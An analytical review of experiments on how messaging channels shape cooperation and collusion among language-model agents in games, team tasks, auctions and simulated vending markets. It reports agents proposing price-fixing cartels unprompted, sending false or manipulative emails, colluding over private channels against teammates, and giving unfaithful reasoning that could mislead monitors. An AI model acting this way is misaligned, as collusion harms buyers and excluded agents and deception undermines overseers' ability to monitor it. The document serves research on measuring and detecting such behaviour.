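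It is unclear why the number matters so much with broadcast messages, since agents could count the words they saw. A small change in wording may occasionally change an early choice, and the resulting failure may then discourage the other agents. In the baseline, agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 85% in the fifth. El Mir and colleagues also set the models' temperature to zero, which makes repeated games with the same prompt very similar. The margins of error therefore cover only the variation between games with these exact prompts and exclude any variation that rewording them would cause.

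In the ring and star, leaving out the number of players may also lead agents to undercount their partners, which lowers how sure they need to be of each one to hunt stag. An outer agent in the undisclosed star reads only the hub's word and may think it has one partner, in which case it needs to be only 30% sure of that partner. An agent in the undisclosed ring may think it has two partners and need to be about 55% sure of each. An agent that knows it has three partners needs to be 67% sure of each.

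The undisclosed version is therefore a poor test of whether lost information matters, because an agent that doesn't know about a fourth player has no reason to want that player's message. El Mir and colleagues had a good reason to remove the number, since agents that knew there were four players could have noticed a missing word. But removing it may have changed the game the agents thought they were playing, as well as hiding the gap in what they could read.

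### The question about safety and the missing history

In the disclosed version, the prompt asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said, then asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" This invites doubt in a game where cautious agents hunt hare. The question seems to have done little harm in the disclosed broadcast condition, but that condition had no unseen players. It could have a much stronger effect when some players' messages are hidden.

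Some doubt would be reasonable even without the question. Suppose an agent in the disclosed ring reads "stag" from both neighbours and is 95% sure that each will hunt stag. It should still hunt stag if it thinks the unseen player is at least 33% likely to do so. An outer agent in the star that is 95% sure of the hub needs to be at least 56% sure of each of the two others. These are low thresholds for a game that so strongly favours agreement. But an agent may expect the others to lose confidence after reading the same notice, and then hunting hare can be its best choice.

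The game history also differed. In the undisclosed ring and star, agents never saw what hidden players had written or done in earlier rounds. The paper doesn't mention removing this history in the disclosed version, where the prompt seems to have hidden only the current round's messages. If so, agents in the disclosed version could read the hidden messages one round late and see every hare choice, whereas in the undisclosed star only the hub could see an outer agent's hare choice. Distrust may therefore have spread more widely in the disclosed version.

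In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested the effect of letting agents see others' past actions when they exchanged no messages. Groups of ten Qwen 2.5 agents played six games of 20 rounds each. By default, each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. They then added up to 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions.

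Adding links made almost no difference in their stag hunt, but the agents coordinated on stag whatever they could see, so there was little failure for the links to spread. The result therefore doesn't show that the missing history is harmless. In a public good game, where agents were tempted to let others contribute, the group did best with no links. The disclosed ring and star may resemble the public good game more closely, because agents had many hare choices to see and react to.

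The history cannot affect the first round, so comparing first-round choices in the disclosed and undisclosed versions would remove this difference. El Mir and colleagues don't report that comparison for the ring and star, but they have released the models' raw responses, so others could make it. Researchers would have to run new games to separate the effect of the notice from that of the question about safety.

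### How much of the conclusion survives

Comparing topologies within each version is fairer than comparing the versions with each other, because the disclosed prompts all state the number of players and ask about safety. That shared wording can't by itself explain why cooperation in the disclosed version was 65 points lower with a ring than with broadcast, and 70 points lower with a star. In the undisclosed version, cooperation was the same with a ring as with broadcast, and 20 points lower with a star.

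Telling agents about hidden messages therefore probably makes them less cooperative. The experiment can't show whether knowing about the hidden messages is enough to cause this, or whether agents lose confidence because they are prompted to dwell on what they can't see. Losing information may also reduce cooperation, since cooperation was 20 points lower in the undisclosed star than in the undisclosed broadcast, even though the prompt didn't mention that messages were missing.

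Hiding a word also removes little information when nearly every agent would write "stag" or something similar, because the others can probably guess it from the words they see. Hiding messages should have a larger effect when each agent knows something that the others need.

In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), agents in networks of 4 to 100 had to reach consensus by messaging only their direct neighbours. The researchers changed the network but kept the model and prompts fixed. Agents reached consensus consistently only when every agent was connected to every other. They had a shared task and no incentive to cheat, so the result shows that network structure can limit coordination, but not that it affects trust.

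Who reads a message can also affect cooperation in games with a conflict of interest. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, cooperation averaged 92% when messages were public but 70% when agents could only write to each other privately.

### Networks that describe relationships

A network in an experiment doesn't always determine who reads whose messages. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* used chain, star and tree networks in GovSim, the simulation of a shared fishery, only to determine which pairs of agents the prompt described as having a relationship. It left the group discussion unchanged.

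The descriptions covered either how favourably the agents regarded each other, how much they trusted each other's statements, or how they responded to each other's opinions. Every agent saw the whole list of relationships. The researchers combined how long the resource lasted, the amount of overfishing and other results into one score, and compared it with the score when the prompt described no relationships.

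With groups of five Llama-3.3-70B agents and wholly positive descriptions of influence, the score rose by 41.0 points with the chain, 27.2 with the star and 0.3 with the tree. All three networks have four links, so the number of relationships can't explain the difference. But each setting had only five runs, and the paper reports no margins of error for these gains. GPT-4.1's scores stayed close to their usual level in all three networks, while those of GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B rose in some settings and fell in others.

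These results show that describing a network can change behaviour even when the channel stays the same, but they don't measure the effect of hiding messages. In groups of three, even stating that every relationship was neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. A notice such as "All 4 players' words are visible to you", which El Mir and colleagues used in the disclosed broadcast condition, might therefore also affect agents, even though it hides nothing.

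### Markets in which only some sellers can talk

No published market or auction experiment with language-model agents appears to vary which sellers can talk. In the double auction, Agrawal and colleagues gave a channel to either all the sellers or none. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a protocol in which sellers announce their plans and every seller can read every announcement.

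A channel between only some of the sellers could have quite different effects. Suppose a third firm, C, joins the earlier Cournot market, where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10. A and B can agree on their outputs to maximise their joint profit, while C chooses its own best response.

| Who coordinates | Output of A and B | Output of C | Price | Profit of A and B | Profit of C |
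|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.5 each | 22.5 | 32.50 | 506 each | 506 |
| A and B | 15 each | 30 | 40 | 450 each | 900 |
| All three | 15 each | 15 | 55 | 675 each | 675 |

If A and B coordinate, the price rises by 7.50, but both firms earn less than they would under competition. C earns more than it would in a full cartel, because it expands its output while A and B restrict theirs. A and B might therefore abandon their agreement after a few rounds, or try to persuade C to join if they could reach it. A study that measured only the price would count the channel as helping A and B to collude, even though the agreement lowered their profits.

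## When agents' words and actions disagree

In the Cournot example, A and B's agreement raised the price but lowered their own profits, so a score based on their messages would be very different from one based on their earnings. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) scored the same agents both ways. When two members of a team had a private channel, a judge model rated the team's messages as more collusive, but the two did not reliably do better relative to their teammates. In studies of markets where agents can always message each other, the agents often propose fixing prices, but these studies can't show whether the proposals raised prices.

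### A team with a private channel

In one of the three tasks in *COLOSSEUM*, each agent acts for a software engineer and can claim a ticket, a small job such as testing or reviewing code. All the agents know how urgent each ticket is and how much effort it takes, but only the engineer's own agent knows the engineer's skills and free hours, which determine how well a ticket suits that engineer. The team gains points for each ticket claimed, with more for urgent ones, and loses points for duplicate claims and for tickets that suit their engineers poorly. The agents all aim to maximise the team's score. They discuss their plans for several rounds, then each claims at most one ticket.

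Nakamura and colleagues divide this score into a reward for each agent. An agent's regret is the most it could have earned by choosing differently, with everyone else's choices fixed, minus what it did earn. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the two with the private channel. In this invented example, A and B share the channel:

| | Reward earned | Best reward available | Regret |
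|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| **B** | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| **C** | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| **D** | 5 | 8 | 3 |

A and B average a regret of 1, and C and D average 4, so the coalition advantage is 3. If the averages were 2 and 3 in a matching game with only a public channel, the advantage there would be 1, so the private channel would have raised it by 2.

Taken literally, this definition can miss an obvious form of collusion. Suppose there are four tickets, worth 10, 8, 4 and 3, and the penalty for a duplicate claim is larger than the value of any ticket. If A and B reserve the two best tickets and C and D take the other two, no agent can gain by switching, so everyone's regret is 0 and so is the coalition advantage. The advantage can also rise for innocent reasons, such as a careless choice by C, or A and B using their channel to avoid claiming the same ticket.

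For the text measure, GPT-5.4 scored the messages from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5. Nakamura and colleagues averaged its scores over three differently worded sets of instructions.

### Results for 19 models

Nakamura and colleagues tested each of 19 models on ten randomly generated problems, with and without the private channel. They picked the two agents at random, described the channel neutrally, and did not suggest colluding. In a further condition, they told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

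| Compared with the public channel alone | No prompt to collude | Prompted to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

The first row, without a prompt to collude, is close to what chance alone would produce. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, there would be a 32% chance of it rising in at least 11 of the 19 models. There would be only a 1% chance of it rising in at least 15, so chance is a much weaker explanation for the result with the prompt.

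The figures of 11 and 2 are also not comparable, because any rise in coalition advantage counts, while the judge score has to rise by a full point. Nakamura and colleagues interpret the two figures as a sign of hidden collusion, which shows up in actions but not in messages.

Their significance tests, in an appendix, suggest the opposite. Averaged over the 19 models, the private channel raised the judge score by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on it or even lowered it. In the appendix, Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe the result as mainly attempted collusion, which appears in messages but not reliably in actions. The tests are better evidence because they use the size of every change and don't depend on the researchers' choice of threshold.

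Results for single models are very noisy. Nakamura and colleagues extended the test of GPT-4.1-mini from 10 problems to 50 and found that the channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). The effect size they report implies that differences between matched runs have a standard deviation of about 7.5. With ten problems, the margin of error would be about 5, far more than the average rise of 0.31.

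The larger test, on 50 problems, is some evidence that a private channel can change agents' actions even when no prompt tells them to collude. But the researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini for this test because its advantage had risen a lot in the first ten problems, and they seem to have included those ten in the 50. Testing only on the 40 new problems would have avoided this selection bias.

### Why the judge saw more collusion

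Part of the rise in the judge score may come from the judge's instructions. Two of the three sets of instructions ask whether agents tried to influence or manipulate others on different channels. When agents have only a public channel, they can't do this, so the judge has little reason to give a high score. Once the private channel exists, planning between the two agents can raise the score even if it does no harm.

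Some of the private planning was harmless or even helpful. In one message sent without any prompt to collude, an agent told its partner which task it was claiming, suggested what the partner might take, and proposed that they avoid duplicates, which benefits the whole team.

Nakamura and colleagues also had three people rate 36 of the transcripts. The judge matched the human consensus about as well as an individual rater did. Its rankings correlated less with the raters' on the two sets of instructions about other channels (0.37 and 0.42) than on the simplest set (0.67). A third of the transcripts came from agents that had been told to collude, which should be easier to recognise, so the overall agreement doesn't show that the judge can distinguish collusion from harmless planning.

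Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge another limit. The private channel lets the two agents exchange more messages as well as communicate in secret. The extra messages might improve the agents' choices even if everyone could read them. A second public channel would also allow more messages, but without secrecy, so comparing it with the private one would help separate the two effects.

### Collusion on paper

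Nakamura and colleagues use "collusion on paper" to describe agents that plan to collude in their messages but often choose actions that don't serve the plan. Agents running on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did this even though they had been told to collude. To test whether other agents were claiming the best tickets first, the researchers let the colluders choose before everyone else. The colluders' coalition advantage rose only slightly, and they still did not take better tickets that were available.

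More aggressive instructions did not bring agents' actions closer to their words. Coalition advantage rose more when Nakamura and colleagues told two of six Kimi K2 agents only to maximise their joint reward than when they also encouraged the pair to deceive the other four.

Across the 19 models, larger rises in the judge score did not tend to come with larger rises in coalition advantage. The correlation was −0.24 without a prompt to collude and −0.14 with one, and neither differs significantly from zero. This is only weak evidence that words and actions are unrelated, because noise in each model's results also pushes a correlation towards zero. Comparing models also can't show whether, for any one model, the pair gained most in the runs with the most collusive messages.

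One experiment suggests that private messages do affect actions when agents are told to collude. In 40 pairs of runs with GPT-5.4 mini, Nakamura and colleagues compared an ordinary private channel with one that a monitor could read. The monitor used the public channel to report any planning between the colluders. With the monitor, coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 (95% interval for the fall, 0.71 to 6.06). The reports may have discouraged the colluders from carrying out their plans, or helped the other agents respond to them.

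An agent's stated reasoning can also be a poor guide to its prices. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment in which the model with the most faithful stated reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model's reasoning openly stated an intention to cooperate but was otherwise unfaithful. A monitor that treated faithful reasoning as a sign of competitive behaviour would have been wrong about the first model.

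### Emails between vending businesses

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the AI testing company Andon Labs, agents (usually four) run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. They buy stock, set prices, watch each other's prices and send private emails. Their instructions are to run a profitable business and don't mention collusion or deception. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulations, which together used 13 models.

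A judge model labelled each email, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims. About 21% concerned collusion, which is roughly 68 emails, or under 3% of all emails.

In one of these emails, Claude Opus 4.6 told Gemini 3 Pro that several operators were discussing prices "to keep margins healthy for everyone". It suggested $2.50 for most items and $3.00 for water, and asked Gemini to match them. Its private reasoning also mentioned contacting the other operator about pricing, so the proposal was deliberate.

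The judge's count may be too low. On 50 emails that one of the researchers had labelled, its reported accuracy implies that it found four of the seven misaligned emails and wrongly flagged one of the other 43. If it misses attempts to collude at a similar rate, the true share of collusive emails could be closer to 5%, though seven emails are too few to correct the count reliably.

Sellers could send fewer collusive emails without colluding less, because once they have agreed on a price they may have little more to write about it. Li and colleagues found that the odds of an email being misaligned fell by about 10% with every 30 simulated days, but they did not report this trend for collusion alone.

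### Promises kept and prices agreed

Li and colleagues tested whether agents acted on their misaligned emails by checking promises to transfer money or goods. Agents kept 56.9% of the 58 such promises in misaligned emails, but only 31.5% of the 467 in neutral ones. The same pattern held for all four models with at least five promises of each kind.

This is evidence that agents can act on what they write in misaligned emails, but it doesn't show that they kept their price agreements. A transfer is a single act, while a seller that agrees to a minimum price has to keep to it day after day, even when it could gain customers by undercutting the others. In addition, most misaligned emails made false claims and did not discuss collusion, so few of the 58 promises may have come from emails about prices.

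The higher rate might not be due to the misalignment. About 85% of the false claims concerned past payments or deliveries, so the emails containing them may often have been about deals already under way. A promised transfer could be more likely to happen in such a deal whether or not the email contained a false claim. The simulator records prices as well as transfers, so researchers could test whether sellers charged the agreed price and for how long, but Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

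According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), agents in a later Arena run were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This lowered its margin from 65 cents to 64, but would raise its profit if even a few more customers bought from it.

Sol broke the agreement at once, but its new price was only one cent below the agreed minimum. Whether buyers were worse off depends on what Sol would have charged without the agreement and on how the other sellers responded. Even though Sol broke it, the agreement could still have raised prices by giving the sellers a high starting point.

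Futurism reports another case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the Arena, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and the agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" The agent's emailed proposal to Gemini also priced water at $3, though the two accounts may describe different runs. The agent's claim of success shows what it believed, but not that the price would have stayed lower without the emails, because sellers sometimes raise prices without communicating.

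Counts of cartels also depend on how much agents write. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents.

Suppose that every email had the same independent chance of starting a cartel. If Opus 4.8 formed one in a third of its runs, an agent that sent six times as many emails would form one in 1 − (2/3)⁶, or 91%, of its runs, which is more than the 75% that Andon Labs observed. Emails are not independent, and the company found that the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5. Even so, the calculation shows that the number of cartels alone is a poor measure of how inclined a model is to collude.

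### An auction and a price war with messages always on

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, mentioned earlier under its other title, *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, studied an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Over eight rounds, they could privately message anyone, including agents on the other side of the market. The prompts told them to maximise profit and explained how to send messages, but did not suggest coordinating. OpenAI's o3 then gave each game's logs an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

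Many of the quoted messages are plain attempts to fix prices. Sellers proposed minimum asks, took turns winning the best bid, and urged each other not to undercut. One seller wrote, "We've pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83." That figure comes from the seller's message, not from a comparison with silent games.

Some agents received high illegality scores without trying to raise prices. In one variant, agents could message only those on the other side of the market. A Claude Opus 4 seller arranged to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, which set the trade price at the midpoint, 52. The judge gave this a 9. It gave a 10 to a DeepSeek R1 seller that arranged a trade at 32 and told the buyer that they would undercut the others. In another game, it gave a 9 to a seller that made deals with a buyer below rival sellers' minimum prices.

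These deals may be unfair to the other traders in a sealed-bid auction, but a seller that undercuts its rivals is more likely to break a cartel than to support one. The judge scored both as illegal coordination. In the double-auction experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the judge read sellers' reasoning instead of their messages. This avoided some of the problems of scoring messages, but the judge's score still could not replace prices as a measure of collusion.

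Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured collusion from prices in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, but allowed messages in every run. Three sellers with a cost of 10 posted prices for ten rounds, and the cheapest seller won each sale. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed high (15 or more). This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, none of five when the prompt added advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when it also described a patient personality.

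Huang and colleagues call this tacit collusion because the prompts did not mention coordination. But the sellers could broadcast their intentions every round, so any coordination could have been explicit. With five runs per prompt, the difference between none and three could easily be chance.

In another of their experiments, an agent gave different reasons for the same action. Three agents shared a computer processor with 20 cheap hours, and each needed ten hours for a two-stage job. After finishing a stage, an agent could move one of the others to the front of the queue. Agent A was first in line and moved C ahead of B in four of six trials. In some of these it explained that it was creating an ally, and in others that the move would destabilise its competitors without harming itself. A measure based on the queue would score these choices identically, but a judge reading the explanations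 might call only the first kind collusion.

### What these markets show without a silent condition

The Arena and the auction both show that agents propose price-fixing when they can message each other, even if nobody has suggested it. Models from several developers did this in the auction, and agents did it in year-long simulations in the Arena. A condition without messaging would add nothing to this finding, because agents that can't send messages can't propose anything.

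Researchers need a condition without messages to show that the proposals raised prices. Messages don't always raise prices. In one of the price-setting markets described earlier, prices were lower when agents could talk.

High prices after a proposal are also weak evidence that the proposal worked. The patient agents studied by Keppo and colleagues kept prices high without communicating, and their stated reasons emphasised avoiding destructive price wars. If they had been able to message each other, they might have given the same reasons, and an observer might then have credited the messages with the high prices.

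Comparing runs with and without a price-fixing proposal does not reliably show how much proposals raise prices. A model that prefers high prices may also be more likely to propose them, which would make proposals look more effective than they are. Or sellers may propose a minimum price because a price war has just begun, which would make proposals look less effective.

A single-seller run also cannot replace a test in which rivals compete without email. Twelve models earned an average of $1,447 in the Arena and $3,076 when they ran a vending business alone. Removing the rivals removes competition for customers as well as the emails, so the difference does not isolate the emails' effect.

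### When the agreement is itself the offence

One reply is that the effect on prices may not matter. Li and colleagues point out that antitrust law in both the United States and the European Union treats an agreement between competitors to coordinate prices as a violation in itself, even if the parties never carry it out. On this view, the vending agents' agreement to charge at least $2.15 was already an offence, even though Sol charged $2.14.

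This is a good reason to study messages in their own right. A company that lets an agent negotiate with competitors would want to know how often it offers to fix prices, whether or not the offers succeed. Price data alone would not show the agreements that agents made and then broke.

The legal reply justifies counting agreements, but the text measures in these studies often count something broader. Li and colleagues label an email as collusion if it proposes fixing prices, whatever the recipient does next. A proposal that a rival refuses or ignores is not an agreement, and Li and colleagues describe their rule as a measure of messages, not a legal conclusion. The auction judge also gave high scores to deals between a buyer and a seller, who are not competitors. A measure based on the legal reply would need to identify competing sellers, specific terms and some sign of acceptance.

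The legal test also leaves out some of the harm that economists care about. Li and colleagues never flag a seller for raising or matching prices on its own initiative, because they treat this as ordinary competition. Two silent agents could therefore charge far more than the competitive price without being flagged, while two that agreed on a minimum price and immediately undercut it would be flagged, even though buyers would be better off with them.

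## Comparing studies that use different channels

A count of price-fixing emails and a rise in price measure different things. Even two price rises may not be comparable if the sellers in one market could communicate differently from those in the other. The table shows who could talk to whom in the main experiments, and how.

| Experiment | Who reads messages, and when | Form, and what agents are told | Silent condition | What else differed | What moved |
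|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues, double auction | All other sellers, next round | One free-text message; no stated purpose | Yes | A field for planning the message | Asks higher and closer together, judge score higher; price and profit uncertain |
| Wu and colleagues, price setting | The other seller, before pricing | Three turns each per round, on any topic | Yes | Extra drafting before each price | Prices higher |
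| Neves and Bussmann, price setting | The other seller, each round | Free conversation | Yes | Encouragement to explore, absent from some silent runs | Profits and most prices lower |
| Piatti and colleagues, fishery | Whole group, after each catch | Group chat, described as a chance to negotiate | Yes | Possibly the mayor's report and agents' notes | Fewer large harvests, more equal shares; survival and earnings uncertain |
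| Tirapongprasert and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma and public good | Partner in one game, everyone in the other; next round | One sentence, written after acting although the prompt says before | Yes | Silent prompt says that agents cannot communicate | Neutral agents more forgiving; lone deceivers richer in the public good game |
| *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, four two-player games | Partner, before acting | One sentence that may not disclose the action | Yes | Several paragraphs of instructions | Less switching, more cooperation |
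| Buscemi and colleagues, the same types of game | Partner, before acting | English or ten numbers | Yes | Instructions to stay in character | Cooperation up or down, depending on the model |
| *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, stag hunt | Everyone, before acting | One word, to help agents coordinate | Yes | Silent prompt mentions the risk of failure | Cooperation higher |
| El Mir and colleagues, stag hunt | Everyone, neighbours or a hub; before acting | One word; some prompts disclose who can read it | No | Number of players, a question about safety, visible history | Cooperation lower with disclosed limits |
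| Nakamura and colleagues, team task | Two agents privately and everyone publicly, before acting | Free text; neutral description of the private channel | No, the public channel stays open | More messages for the pair | Judge score higher; coalition advantage uncertain |
| Li and colleagues, vending businesses | The recipient, at any time | Private emails | No | No comparison | No comparison |

All these messages are cheap talk. In all eight experiments with a silent condition, the researchers also changed the agents' instructions or procedure when they removed the messages. Some of these changes are unavoidable, because agents need instructions for writing messages.

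### How much a channel lets agents agree on

An agreement takes at least a proposal and a reply, and the studies differ in when agents can first exchange both. The sellers in Wu and colleagues' market could do so before setting their first prices. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, both agents write before reading each other's message, so a reply to a first-round proposal arrives in round 2 of 10. In the double auction, sellers write after setting their asks, so a seller that makes a proposal in round 1 reads the first reply at the start of round 3. Some fishing groups emptied the lake before they had exchanged any messages.

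The form of a message also limits what agents can agree on. One word, such as "stag", can name an action, but agents forming a cartel need to communicate a price or quantity and preferably a threat. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows how much the form can matter even when agents have no reason to deceive each other. In one of its tasks, one agent knows what a customer ordered and another knows the product's specifications. If there are two equally likely types of connector, each agent can correctly report a 50% chance that the order and product match, but they can't tell whether the two match until they exchange the connector types. Over 60 test cases with several specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the specifications gave 60.

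The order of messages mattered in another task, where one agent held a table and another knew which entry they needed. With a limit of 64 tokens (short units of text), the agents answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the agent with the table sent as much of it as would fit. They answered all 100 correctly when the other agent asked for the entry first. Asking first gave no advantage when the table was small enough to fit within the limit in a compact code.

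With a higher limit, the reader received an entire table of 1,024 entries but still answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. When given more room to reason, it got all 25 right. Chu and Shen therefore separate what a format can carry, what agents choose to send, and what the reader manages to use. An experiment that only compares final results with and without messages can't distinguish between these three.

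### Why an effect does not carry over to another study

A result such as "communication raised collusion by 30 points" depends on how much the agents colluded without communication. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, the same one-word channel raised cooperation by 96.7 points in groups that started at 0% and by 47.8 points in groups that started at 52.2%. The second increase could not have been larger because cooperation reached 100%.

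Starting rates also explain much of the average result in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, where messages cut the rate at which agents switched actions by an average of 44.9 percentage points. Without messages, Qwen and Granite agents switched more than 90% of the time, which left room for a large drop. In the Harmony game, Qwen's rate fell from 99.8% to 9.3%, while Gemma's fell from 13.4% to 11.0%. Relative to their starting rates, these are drops of 91% and 18%. The messages seem to have affected Gemma less, but comparing the drops in percentage points exaggerates the difference.

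Baselines without messages can differ even within one paper. Madmoun and Lahlou report two for their public good game with punishment: an average payoff of 184.4 tokens, and 211.7 for a control group that apparently played the same game. With messages, the average was 127.5, which is about 57 tokens below the first baseline and 84 below the second. Contributions rose from 48% to 71% relative to the first baseline, so reporting only contributions would make the channel look successful even though payoffs fell.

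The baseline without the channel being tested differs between studies. In the double auction, the baseline prompt leaves messages out, whereas Tirapongprasert and colleagues tell agents that they cannot communicate. In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, the prompt without messages also states the number of rounds and asks agents to maximise their score across all rounds, while the prompts with messages do neither. In the team task of Nakamura and colleagues, agents without the private channel could still talk in public.

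Using one study's no-message condition as the baseline for a similar study is risky. El Mir and colleagues reused the stag hunt and models from Madmoun and Lahlou, but in their baseline condition, where everyone could read every word, agents chose stag 89% of the time, compared with 96.7% in the earlier study. The later experiment ran for five rounds instead of three and used a lower temperature. It also dropped the prompt's descriptions of stag as the best collective outcome and hare as the low-risk one. Any of these changes could also have altered play without messages, so the earlier study's 0% stag rate without messages may be the wrong baseline for the later one.

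Text measures have a further problem, because silent agents may produce nothing to score. For example, if a study entered zero for the share of messages that silent fishing agents spent negotiating, any negotiation among agents that can talk would look like an effect of the channel on behaviour.

Finally, some groups have little room to improve. Some fishing agents lasted all 12 months even without discussion, so their survival times don't show whether discussion would have helped a struggling group.

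### What the collusion index can compare

Seller messages raised the average price by $2.81 in the double auction, while conversation raised it by about $1 in Wu and colleagues' market. But the possible range of prices was also wider in the auction.

The collusion index divides a rise in price by the gap between the competitive price and the cartel price. In the auction, the cartel price is $10 above the competitive price that Agrawal and colleagues chose, so a rise of $2.81 increased the index by 0.28. In the price-setting market the gap is $2, so a rise of about $1 increased the index by 0.5. Conversation therefore moved prices a larger share of the way to the cartel price in the price-setting market, although the rise in dollars was smaller.

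The reliability of the comparison depends on the competitive prices used to calculate the index. If zero on the index were set at the auction sellers' cost of $80, the index would rise by only 0.14. This would change the size of the difference between the two markets but not their ranking.

A similar index for the fishery could run from zero, for the 20 tons that each agent gets if the group empties the lake at once, to one, for the maximum of 120 tons. The GPT-4o agents that talked caught 71 tons each, so they would score 0.51. In a market, that score measures harm to a third party, because it means that sellers have raised the price about halfway to the cartel level at buyers' expense. In the fishery, the same score measures no such harm, and it could mean either that the group fished too cautiously and left a healthy lake or that it overfished and destroyed the lake partway through the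 year.

Judge scores don't fit on the scale because their endpoints come from the wording of the judge's instructions, not from competitive or cartel outcomes. The judge in the double auction scored from 1 to 4, and the one used by Nakamura and colleagues scored from 0 to 5. A move from 1 to 2 may also represent a much smaller change in behaviour than a move from 3 to 4. Rescaling both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable.

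### Messages that track actions and messages that change them

Comparing what messages do within each game is more promising. Researchers can find positive signaling (messages correlate with the sender's actions) without positive listening (messages change the receiver's actions), or the reverse.

Lowe and colleagues, who drew this distinction, trained pairs of agents on simple games whose payoffs changed every round. In games with two actions, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202. When the researchers repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent could read it, the mutual information was almost the same, at 0.198. Messages and actions were linked because the same internal layers produced both. With separate networks for messages and actions, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

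Language-model agents can show a similar link simply because the prompt for writing a message includes the action the agent has just chosen, as in the experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues.

Studies can also easily miss that an agent is listening. Suppose one player always announces its action truthfully and the other always chooses the best reply. If the payoffs change from game to game, the best reply to "A" may be A half the time and B the other half. Averaged over the games, the second player's actions would show no relationship to the messages, even though that player relied on every one. Replaying each decision with a different message avoids this problem. When Lowe and colleagues did this in their own two-action games, changing the message made almost no difference in 89% of cases.

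If agents signal their plans in messages but don't act on the messages they receive, a measure based on message text could rise while prices stay the same. A deceiver needs the other agents to listen and act on its promises, even though those promises reveal little about what it will do.

### A sequence of conditions

Running the following conditions with the same models and game would help separate the effects of message content, the hint agents get from being offered a channel, the extra reasoning involved in writing, and the extra text a judge model has to read. The figures are invented and describe two sellers in a market with a competitive price of $10 and a cartel price of $20.

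| Condition (invented figures) | Average price | Change from previous row | Runs judged collusive | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | $12.00 | | 10% | |
| Channel announced, messages not delivered | $13.00 | +$1.00 | 30% | +20 points |
| Placebo messages delivered | $13.50 | +$0.50 | 35% | +5 points |
| Real messages delivered | $16.00 | +$2.50 | 80% | +45 points |
| Same transcripts, message-derived text removed | $16.00 | $0 | 45% | −35 points |

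An ordinary comparison of the silent and open conditions would show a $4.00 rise and an increase in the collusion index from 0.2 to 0.6. In the sequence, $2.50 of the rise comes from the content of the messages, $0.50 from receiving any message, and $1.00 from announcing the channel and writing messages that nobody receives.

The judge's figure rises by 70 points from the first condition to the fourth, but half of that increase disappears when the judge can no longer read text derived from messages. The last row gives a fairer comparison with the 10% in silent runs, where the judge had no messages to read. It is not necessarily closer to the true rate of collusion, because an agreement in a message is real evidence. Deleting only the messages would not be enough for a fair comparison, because agents may repeat their contents in private notes, as sellers in the double auction did.

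The second condition combines the effect of the hint with the effect of writing. Researchers could separate them by adding a condition in which agents aren't told about a channel but write a private note about the other seller before each decision. These agents would do the extra reasoning without getting the hint.

Withholding messages also needs care. In the prompt used by Agrawal and colleagues, a seller with an empty inbox reads that no messages arrived from other sellers in the previous round. A seller that expects messages might interpret this as a refusal to cooperate. One solution is to warn agents in every condition with a channel that some messages may not arrive, so that an empty inbox reveals less about the other seller. Lowe and colleagues also warn that, in the agents they studied, deleting messages can disrupt a neural network simply because it has rarely seen such input.

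### Choosing a placebo

Zhang and Emu tested models that pass each other internal states. They used three controls: no message, a message about a different problem, and a message that the receiving model had generated for itself using the same amount of computation. The message about a different problem is a better placebo than a list of unrelated facts because it keeps the form of a real message.

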